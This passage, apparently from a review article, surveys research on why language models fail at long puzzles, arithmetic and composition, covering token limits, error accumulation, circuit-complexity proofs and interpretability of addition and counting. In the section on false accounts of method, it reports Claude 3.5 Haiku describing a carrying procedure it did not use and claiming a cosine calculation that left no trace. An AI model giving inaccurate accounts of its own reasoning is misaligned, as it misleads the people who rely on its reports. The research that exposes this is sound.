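The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at around eight. In the river crossing, it failed with only three pairs, after about four valid moves. Every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero on every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that point, the models started to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit.

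Critics objected that large towers require more text than a model can write. A 15-disk tower takes 32,767 moves, and at roughly ten tokens per move, the list would take about 330,000 tokens, around five times the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed towers of more than 12 disks. A 12-disk list would still take about 41,000 tokens, and the prompt required models to include the complete list for each solution they explored as well as in the final answer, so they could easily reach the limit. But length can't explain the failures with eight disks, where the list would take about 2,600 tokens and the first wrong move came at around move 40.

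The river-crossing results had a more serious flaw because some of the puzzles were impossible, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no way to get everyone across, so failing these puzzles is not evidence about a model's ability. The revised study includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Most models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, so this correction does not change the main result.

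*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked models for a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of the moves themselves. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one does not demonstrate reasoning. A model could indeed recall the program, but the result still shows that these models had a correct method available, and that failure to list the moves is not evidence that a model lacks one.

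The comment also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, while other puzzles require a search among many possibilities. This could explain why a model can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but fail after four river crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have seldom seen them. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

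The collapse may come from a failure of reasoning or from many small slips. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disk labels shuffled so that models couldn't recite a memorized list. Accuracy fell with the number of moves as expected if random errors accumulate. It followed the same pattern on the list problem from Dziri and colleagues, even though the prompt included the full algorithm. These results favor small slips, but the good fit doesn't rule out other causes.

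Shojaee and colleagues tested a narrower version of this idea, that the models fail because software picks tokens partly at random. With random choices, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. When it always took its most probable token, it collapsed at eight, so random token choice did not cause the collapse. However, a network can make mistakes in its calculations without any randomness.

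Some results do not fit a constant risk of error per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If every move were equally risky, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier, except by chance.

### Giving the model the plan

Researchers can test whether a model lacks a method by supplying one. Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The result was the same for a less famous puzzle, in which two groups of checkers swap places on a line. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps.

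In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that the models knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to execute it to the end. They designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

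Nearly all the open models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer directly, without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones with almost the same accuracy on the first turn. Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal in long tasks. If every step succeeds with probability p and no mistake is repaired, a model has a 50% chance of reaching the end of a task with

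H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A test of single steps would record an improvement of less than one percentage point, while the length of task the model could complete would grow tenfold.

The real models did worse than this formula suggests, because their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns of the conversation. In some runs they replaced all the model's answers with correct ones, and in others they inserted a chosen share of wrong answers. They then measured accuracy on turn 100.

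Even with a perfect history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation was part of the problem. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect in that condition. But every model made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and greater size did not help. Because Sinha and colleagues controlled the history, this is strong evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that models are trained to predict the next token, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

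With thinking enabled, the Qwen3 models did not show this effect and were as accurate after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since the conversation did not keep their earlier reasoning and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped the models without thinking. Telling those models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

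Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest ordinary models could not add more than six. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These are all models from 2025, so the points at which the slightly older models in Apple's study collapsed are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Adding a list is also easier than solving a puzzle in one important respect, because the numbers can be added in any order and do not have to form a single chain.

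### Losing track and stopping early

Even with a plan and reliable steps, a model can lose its place. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment by Pai and Xian in which a model had to carry information through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before. They recorded arithmetic errors separately from errors in the information carried forward, and found that the model could lose count of the rounds when it had to keep the count implicitly. In the paper's own test, the model wrote the counter out each time and did not lose count. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that writing down intermediate results makes them more reliable.

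Models can become less accurate on a problem after solving other problems, even unrelated ones. Golikov and colleagues gave models several such mathematics problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models lost accuracy, while the leading closed models were less affected. The last problem was no harder than before, so the earlier problems must have caused the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the models confused the problems or did worse because there was more text.

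A more direct test removes the history. *LEAD* (2026) compares two ways of having a model solve the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle when the prompt already contains the best strategy. The model either writes the whole solution in one continuous text, or receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. If it succeeds at isolated moves but fails in the continuous text, it must be struggling with the accumulated text or its own earlier mistakes. If it also fails at isolated moves, it can't reliably apply the strategy even once.

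Stopping early is harder to diagnose than reaching a token limit, which is visible in the record. The models in Apple's study may have produced less and less reasoning because they gave up, settled on a wrong shortcut, or had been trained to keep replies to a certain length. Token counts alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

Success is also ambiguous, because a model could recite the 31 moves for five disks from memory, just as it could the farmer's seven crossings. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that high benchmark scores could come from better reasoning, training on similar problems or a larger token budget. Shuffling the disks' labels makes recitation less likely, but a model can still recall the general method, so these experiments can't show whether it would have found that method on its own.

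## Proofs and training experiments on what networks can compute and learn

Tests of finished models show where they fail, but can't show whether a network of that kind could do the calculation at all. A model may fail because no setting of its weights would solve the problem, or because training didn't find one that would. Proofs can establish what a network of a given design can compute. To find out what such networks learn, researchers train or retrain models so that they can control the relevant training examples.

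### The limit on a single pass

Nearly all language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an operation called attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation combines it. A layer processes every position in the text at once, so a transformer can do a lot of work in parallel. But the layers run one after another, and their number is fixed.

Many long problems suit this design. For example, a network can find the remainder when the sum of a thousand numbers is divided by 7 without adding them one at a time. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so attention can average them all at once, and a later calculation can work out the remainder.

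The result of a series of shuffles depends on their order. Suppose five cups, labeled A to E, stand in a row. Each instruction lists the old place of the cup that goes in each new place. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4 moves the cup in place 2 to place 1 and the cup in place 3 to place 2.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
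| 1 3 2 5 4 | D C B E A |

Swapping the first two instructions changes the final row to A E B C D, so counting how often each instruction appears isn't enough to determine the result.

A solver can still save time by merging neighboring instructions. The first two have the same effect as the single instruction 4 2 3 1 5. With enough helpers, the solver could merge all the neighboring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and repeat until one instruction is left. Eight instructions take three rounds of merging, and 1,024 take ten. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit as the list gets longer, while the number of layers in a network stays the same.

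*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers the problem of deciding whether a list of n shuffles returns five objects to their original order. It proves that, if a standard conjecture is true, no transformer design with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for every n without written steps. A fixed number of layers is enough if the number of written steps is proportional to n.

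The limit holds even if the network gets wider for longer inputs, as long as its width grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It also holds if the number of digits the network stores for each number grows in proportion to log n. But it assumes that the decimal point stays in a fixed position, whereas real models use floating-point numbers, in which it can move.

The conjecture is about circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute a simple function such as "and", "or" or "not". Fixed-depth circuits have a set number of layers and include gates that take a majority vote over many inputs. Logarithmic-depth circuits have only basic two-input gates, but their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. The conjecture, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve some problems that fixed-depth circuits can't. Under the assumptions above, a fixed-depth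 circuit can imitate a transformer's forward pass. The shuffling problem is as hard as any that logarithmic-depth circuits can solve, so a fixed-depth transformer that solved it at every length would disprove the conjecture. Specialists widely believe the conjecture, but it was still open in August 2026.

### How written steps extend the limit

Li and colleagues' positive result is more general. They show that a fixed-depth transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, by writing a number of steps proportional to T. In the proof, they construct a transformer that writes each gate's output as a token and reads it back to compute the next gate.

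For example, a circuit might compute "x₂ and not x₁", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The network first writes 1, the result of "not x₁". On the next pass, it combines this 1 with x₂ and writes the answer, which is also 1. For the cups, the network could write the whole row after every instruction, as in the table.

The limit on a single pass still holds if the number of steps in a chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input length. An input of about 1,000 tokens might get ten steps. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, and a circuit can check all of them at the same time.

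Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects for up to a million steps, with 64 new problems per step. Some networks gave the result directly. Others wrote the arrangement after each shuffle and could read it back. A third group predicted the same arrangements but couldn't read them back. This comparison tested whether written steps helped only because they provided extra information during training.

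Only the networks that could read back their steps did the task well. The others usually scored about 20%, no better than picking one of the five objects at random. For sums modulo 7, which a network can compute in parallel, shallow networks did well at moderate lengths even when they couldn't read back the intermediate results. These experiments support the theory's explanation of why chain of thought helps, although failure to learn a task in training doesn't prove that a network of that size can't do it.

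### What the proofs do not explain

The proofs concern inputs that can grow without limit, so they don't by themselves explain an error on a short problem. A network with 20 layers that used two for each round of merging could in principle handle 1,024 shuffles in one pass. For very short lists, it could store the answers. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, so there are 120³, or about 1.7 million, possible lists of three shuffles.

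Such limits may not show up in practice. Li and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer that stores its numbers with fixed precision can't determine whether the number of 1s is odd or even for strings of every length. Yet networks with a single layer learned the task in their experiments. Li and colleagues explain that the strings were too short for the limit to matter, and that 16-bit numbers were precise enough at those lengths to behave like the growing precision in their other theorem.

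The limit on serial work therefore can't explain wrong answers to the car wash question or to the river crossing with a big boat, since both take very little work. It is more relevant when a model is asked to give the result of a long calculation immediately, though even then the model may fail well before it reaches any theoretical limit.

The exact limits also depend on how researchers model a transformer mathematically. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists choices that can change the results, including the type of attention, numerical precision and how the network encodes word order. For example, some proofs assume that attention selects a single earlier position, which makes a transformer weaker than one that can average over many. Li and colleagues leave open whether their limit for the shuffling problem still holds when floating-point numbers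 become more precise as inputs grow.

The positive result shows only that suitable weights exist for each input length, and those weights may differ between lengths. It doesn't show that training will find them, or that a network trained on short lists will work on longer ones.

### Multiplication that a network can do but does not learn

Four-digit multiplication shows how large the gap can be between what a network can compute and what it learns. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. A network trained in the ordinary way, on just the questions and answers, got less than 1% of new products entirely right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct.

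The researchers first trained another network of the same size on examples that included the full working. After each pass through the examples, they deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained. This network got all 1,000 test products right without writing any working. Two layers are therefore enough for the task, but ordinary training did not find weights that can do it.

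The difficulty comes from how many parts of the question affect each digit of the answer. Let a₀ and b₀ be the units digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on. To get digit k of the answer, one adds every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, together with the carry from the previous digit:

tₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁.

The answer digit is the last digit of tₖ, and the remaining digits form the next carry, rₖ. For 47 × 36, t₀ is 7 × 6 = 42, so one writes 2 and carries 4. Then t₁ is 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so one writes 9 and carries 4. Finally, t₂ is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, which completes the answer, 1692.

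When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth digit from the right of the answer depends on ten products of one digit from each number. Researchers call this a long-range dependency because the network must combine information from many separate places in the text. The network with ordinary training quickly learned the first digit and the last two digits of the answer, and later learned the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between.

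To see which digits each network used, Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how the network's scores for each digit of the answer changed. The successful network responded to the digits that the method requires. The other network lacked some of the links between the early digits of the question and the middle digits of the answer.

They then added one target to ordinary training, predicting the running total tₖ at each digit. A two-layer network trained this way reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written working. This is good evidence that ordinary training had failed because it did not capture the running total. But this fix is specific to multiplication, and the researchers had to know the method to choose the target.

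A larger network with 12 layers also got only about 1% right. But Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% after ordinary training on multiplication, so their own result is not a general limit on large models. It is also consistent with the perfect scores of recent models on 20-digit products, because those models could write out their working.

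### Whether the layout of the digits is to blame

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the long-range dependency comes from giving a transformer the two numbers as a single line of digits, not from multiplication itself. In the method taught at school, each step involves only a few neighboring digits.

Wei therefore places binary numbers on a grid, where each cell holds the product of a different pair of digits, one from each number. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, adding the cells along each diagonal gives 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, starting from the units. A 2 becomes a 0 with 1 carried to the next place, and after all the carries the result is 100011, or 35. Values move only to neighboring cells.

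A network with 321 parameters, whose input is a 3 × 3 block of cells, learned this rule. It trained on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, then correctly multiplied every test pair, including numbers of 4,096 digits, about 683 times the longest length in training. The tests used only 50 pairs at each of the longer lengths, but perfect scores at eight such lengths make frequent errors unlikely.

The design helps the network a great deal. The grid already contains all the small products, and training supplied the correct next grid for each step, so the network had to learn only one step instead of discovering the method. It could also repeat that step as often as necessary, and used 4,106 steps for the longest numbers. The number of steps grew with the size of the problem, which is consistent with the proofs about serial work.

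Changing the layout was not enough, because transformers given the same grid also learned the single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. Wei therefore blames the combination of layout and network design. This argument is a good reason not to call multiplication inherently difficult for neural networks. But language models are mostly transformers that read digits in a line, and these still have the problem that Bai and colleagues identified. Wei also tested only binary numbers, which have simpler carrying rules than decimals.

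### Chain of thought outside the training distribution

Written steps make more problems solvable, but a network may learn to imitate the steps without learning the operations behind them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training transformers from scratch on short strings of letters. The two main operations were F1, which is rot-13, the 13-letter shift from the cipher tests, and F2, which moves the first letter of the string to the end. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the network wrote the intermediate string before its answer. For example, given APPL with F2 and then F1, it should write PPLA and answer CCYN.

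The networks were always right on combinations they had seen in training. But after training on F1–F1, F1–F2 and F2–F1, their accuracy on F2–F2 was 0.01%, even though the intermediate string was correct every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to copying the most similar combination from training. For example, a network that had not seen F1–F1 might correctly shift each letter of APPL by 13 places (F1) to get NCCY, but then move the first letter to the end (F2), as it had in training, and answer CCYN. The correct answer is APPL, because a second 13-place shift restores the original letters.

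The opposite mismatch occurred in networks trained only on F1–F2, which always answered F2–F1 correctly but always wrote the wrong intermediate string. They still applied the operations in the training order, which happens to give the same answer. A test that scored only answers would have counted this as perfect generalization. When the researchers paired F2 with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order affected the answer, accuracy on the swapped order was zero.

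Similarly, networks trained on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often because they added or dropped a letter to produce a four-letter output.

These networks were tiny, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the tests with networks of up to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, by training them further on a narrower task. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations, but on new combinations of the same operations, Llama scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%. After training on problems with two operations, both scored 0% on problems with one. On problems with three, Llama scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%.

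Small size therefore doesn't explain the failures, but narrow training still might. The labels F1 and F2 had no meaning apart from the training examples, and a network that memorized three recipes would do just as well in training as one that learned two separate operations. Commercial models train on a far wider range of tasks. In the game-rules experiment described earlier, meaningless names reduced accuracy only mildly, but the prompt spelled out the rules. Zhao and colleagues found that a network quickly learned a new combination when a few examples of it, about 0.015% of the data, were included. Their results are better evidence about what networks learn from a narrow set of examples than about how today's leading models reason.

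They also offer a mathematical argument for why performance depends on the training distribution:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

Here R_test is the expected error on new problems, R_train is the average error on m training examples, and B is the largest possible error on any problem. Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training distribution, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

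This formula gives an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that the error must rise with Δ. When a combination never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The error can never exceed B, so the bound gives no information about the tests in which the networks failed, and the case for fragile reasoning depends on the experiments.

### Sentence patterns that become clues

A network can also learn a shortcut from grammar. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, name, verb. In its opening example, a model answers "France" both when asked where Paris is located and when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern.

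To study the effect under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, with vague wording such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the vocabulary would not reveal the subject.

The researchers then changed either the pattern or the words. The table gives the share of cases in which each model still produced the answer from training.

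| Model size | Original sentence | Pattern from another subject | Original pattern, opposite meaning | Original pattern, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.13 |

Switching to another subject's sentence pattern roughly halved the score, while replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed it. The models had evidently learned to use the pattern as a clue, and the largest model was affected at least as much as the others. But the models seldom gave the trained answer when random words filled the same pattern, so the Paris example is more extreme than the typical result.

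The vague wording also makes the drop less surprising. If a sentence mentions only that Paris is associated with something, the answer could be France, Europe or the Seine. The grammatical pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the question was about, and training rewarded the models for using it. A person who learned from the same sentences might use it too. The experiment shows that a model can learn a link between grammar and subject when its training data contains one, but not that the model will rely on this link over the words when they make the question clear.

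Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained. In one task, the models labeled the sentiment of tweets. With near-synonyms in the instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.69 on patterns classed as familiar and 0.36 on the rest, while OLMo 2 7B scored 0.85 and 0.48. Llama 4 Maverick scored the same on both.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the training experiment. The researchers couldn't see how often each pattern had appeared in training, so they classed a pattern as familiar for a given tweet if the model answered correctly with the pattern's exact wording. A model that gets one wording wrong will often get a near-synonym wrong too, so this sorting would produce a gap even if grammar had no effect. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on the data in question. They tested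 no reasoning models.

### The dispute over systematic composition

These studies bear on an older dispute about neural networks. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that stores the relation and the names as separate symbols can normally recombine them. A neural network doesn't have to store them separately, so it could in principle handle one sentence and not the other.

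Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that they had met this challenge. They trained a transformer on many small artificial languages in which made-up words stand for colored discs or for operations on them. For each new language, the network saw a few examples in its input and had to interpret a new phrase without further changes to its weights.

In this example of one such language, "dax" means a red disc, "fep" means a blue one, and English words stand for the operations. "Fep thrice" gives three blue discs, and "dax surround fep" gives red, blue, red. The word "after" puts the part that follows it first, so "dax surround fep after fep thrice" gives blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red.

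Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested Lake and Baroni's most systematic network on 100 new phrases with the same three operations. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colors, which should not affect whether the network is right. The network was right under every assignment for 51 phrases, under only some assignments for 24 and under none for 25.

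The network gave the intended interpretation of the phrase above only 46% of the time, although it had succeeded on a version with "fep" in place of "dax". Its accuracy was 70% if the scoring also allowed another way of grouping the words. Changing the order of the examples raised these figures to 64% and 86%, even though the order did not affect the meaning. The network was right 16% of the time when the color that the examples never combined with an operation was yellow, compared with 62% when it was green.

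It also struggled with small changes to a rule. In training, the operations had produced between two and eight discs. The network couldn't learn an operation that repeated a disc nine times, or even one that left a single disc unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably repeat a disc four times, although its training included both shorter and longer rules.

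This is strong evidence that this network doesn't compose meanings systematically, but the network is small and trained for one task. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with general-purpose designs don't behave systematically, which is a broader claim than their tests support, since they tested only networks of this type. They mention that GPT-4, now an old model, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's task. They also expect that people would handle the new phrases better, but they didn't test this.

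Part of the dispute is about explanation rather than accuracy. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why no mind seems to understand one of the sentences about Ann and Bill but not the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that a language with only four sentences could be stored as a list. Someone who used the list would make no mistakes, but the list wouldn't explain why the four sentences belong together. Likewise, a network could get a perfect score on a test of composition by learning every case separately.

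## Measurements inside the network during arithmetic and counting

To find out whether a network has learned a rule or stored separate cases, researchers examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They have done this mostly for short sums and counting tasks, because they can list the steps these tasks require and look for each one.

### Tools for reading and changing a network

At each token, a transformer holds a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In every layer, an attention step and a feed-forward block each add to this vector. The feed-forward block contains thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

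A linear probe is a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal vectors. To look for letter counts, a researcher collects the vectors h that the network produces for many words and trains a matrix W so that the largest entry of Wh marks the right count. If the probe also works on new words, the vectors contain the count in a form that weighted sums can pick out. But the probe is separate from the network, so its success doesn't show that the network uses the count.

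The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. It converts the vector at that layer into token scores, which gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there. Middle layers may store information in a form this conversion can't read, so failing to find an answer this way doesn't prove that the layer lacks the information.

To test causes, researchers have to change something. They can remove a part of the network by setting its output to zero or to its average over other inputs. They can also copy a part's output from one run into another, which they call activation patching. Take the prompts "The number of a's in apple is", with the answer 1, and "The number of p's in apple is", with the answer 2. A researcher runs the second prompt but gives one part the output it had on the first. Let Δ be the score for 1 minus the average score of its main competitors. The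 part then restores this share of the first prompt's behavior:

(Δ_patched − Δ_second) / (Δ_first − Δ_second).

If Δ is 3 on the first prompt, −1 on the second and 1 after the swap, the part restores half of the preference for the digit 1. A negative share means the part lowers the preference for the right answer.

### Subtraction with a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was a single token, and the models had to answer immediately. Patching showed that in Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (the separate units within an attention step) copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in the second half of the network then produce the answer. Together, these heads and blocks account for 96% of the model's performance on problems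 it gets right.

Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most answers. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as an even first number. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

No single rule that favors a range of numbers or a final digit can subtract 68 from 226, but several together can single out the answer. For example, if one rule gives a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to numbers ending in 8, and a third to numbers from 135 to 165, then 158 gets three points, while 148, 157 and 168 get two each. Nikankin and colleagues describe the first of these rules, and the other two are simplified illustrations. They call this method a "bag of heuristics", which differs from both recalling a stored answer and following a step-by-step procedure.

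To check that the rules cause the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons that implement one rule. Accuracy on problems where that rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and usually by less on other problems. The remaining rules still supported the right answer, which helps explain why accuracy did not fall further. Switching off neurons from several rules that fit a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

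The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rules applied to the failed problems, so the model did not lack rules for them. But those rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support, a difference too small to fully explain the errors.

In another model, Pythia 6.9B, these rules developed gradually over training and already explained most of the arithmetic at the earliest stage tested. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they defined the types of rule themselves, and that a model given one digit per token might work differently.

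### Two paths to 36 + 59

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for its feed-forward blocks that uses "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features affect one another.

For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates the size of the result by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". Another group uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the result ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

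Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" changed the model's answer to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have produced a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6. The model instead answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

The features for particular pairs of digits act as a lookup table, and there is a mathematical reason why the network needs them. A feature adds a contribution u from the first number to a contribution v from the second, and becomes active if the total is positive. A single feature that detected every sum of 5 would have to respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

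[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right is positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate step to avoid this.

The lookup features also work outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the feature for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The reuse of the same feature in a citation is evidence that the model has learned more than individual sums.

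### A false account of the method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. But when the researchers traced how it had reached 95 in that conversation, they found the same rough-size and last-digit features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but learned to add through a separate process.

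A model's explanation of an earlier answer comes from later forward passes. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that these passes may not use the information that produced the answer, since a model can build a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Information can also influence an explanation that never mentions it. Reading more explanations can't show which of these happened. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make such explanations more accurate.

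Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of two versions of a model, from different stages of training, on 100 addition problems. The researchers gave each version written solutions from both. The supplied reasoning clearly affected both versions' answers.

A written step may not correspond to a calculation inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no evidence of a calculation.

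Lindsey and colleagues' failure to find a trace is weaker evidence than the trace they did find, because their method captures only part of what the network does. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it worked.

### What later work changed

Ameisen and colleagues consider their findings broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics. They also see a connection to work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions numbered 0 to 9, moving nine steps forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

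*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a later result by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 8B adds with circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. The model uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays and clock times, even though a year has 12 months and a week has seven days. This reuse makes the rules look less like unrelated tricks. The model still runs several calculations in parallel, and each leaves more than one possible answer until the network combines them.

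When models add long numbers, they may represent quantities closer to those of the school method. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), researchers trained probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models as they added three numbers of 10 or 12 digits. The probes looked for the last digit of each column's own total and for the carry from the column to its right. In a layer-by-layer analysis, the column digit and an estimate of the carry became readable at about the same layer. The post-training study described above tried two ways of changing the carry inside a network, but neither gave clear evidence of how the network uses it, which doesn't show that the carry is absent.

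A network can contain information about the correct answer while it produces a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that probes could recover both the model's answer and the correct answer during three-digit addition, whether or not the two agreed. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. But a linear probe computes weighted sums, so if the network has only stored the two numbers, the probe might be adding them itself. Studies of counting have looked more closely at how the correct number can be recoverable when the model's answer is wrong.

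### Counting letters in a word

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied letter counting, the task in the strawberry episode, in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct next token was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often.

The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Versions trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%, and models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same patterns as those with 2 or 3 billion.

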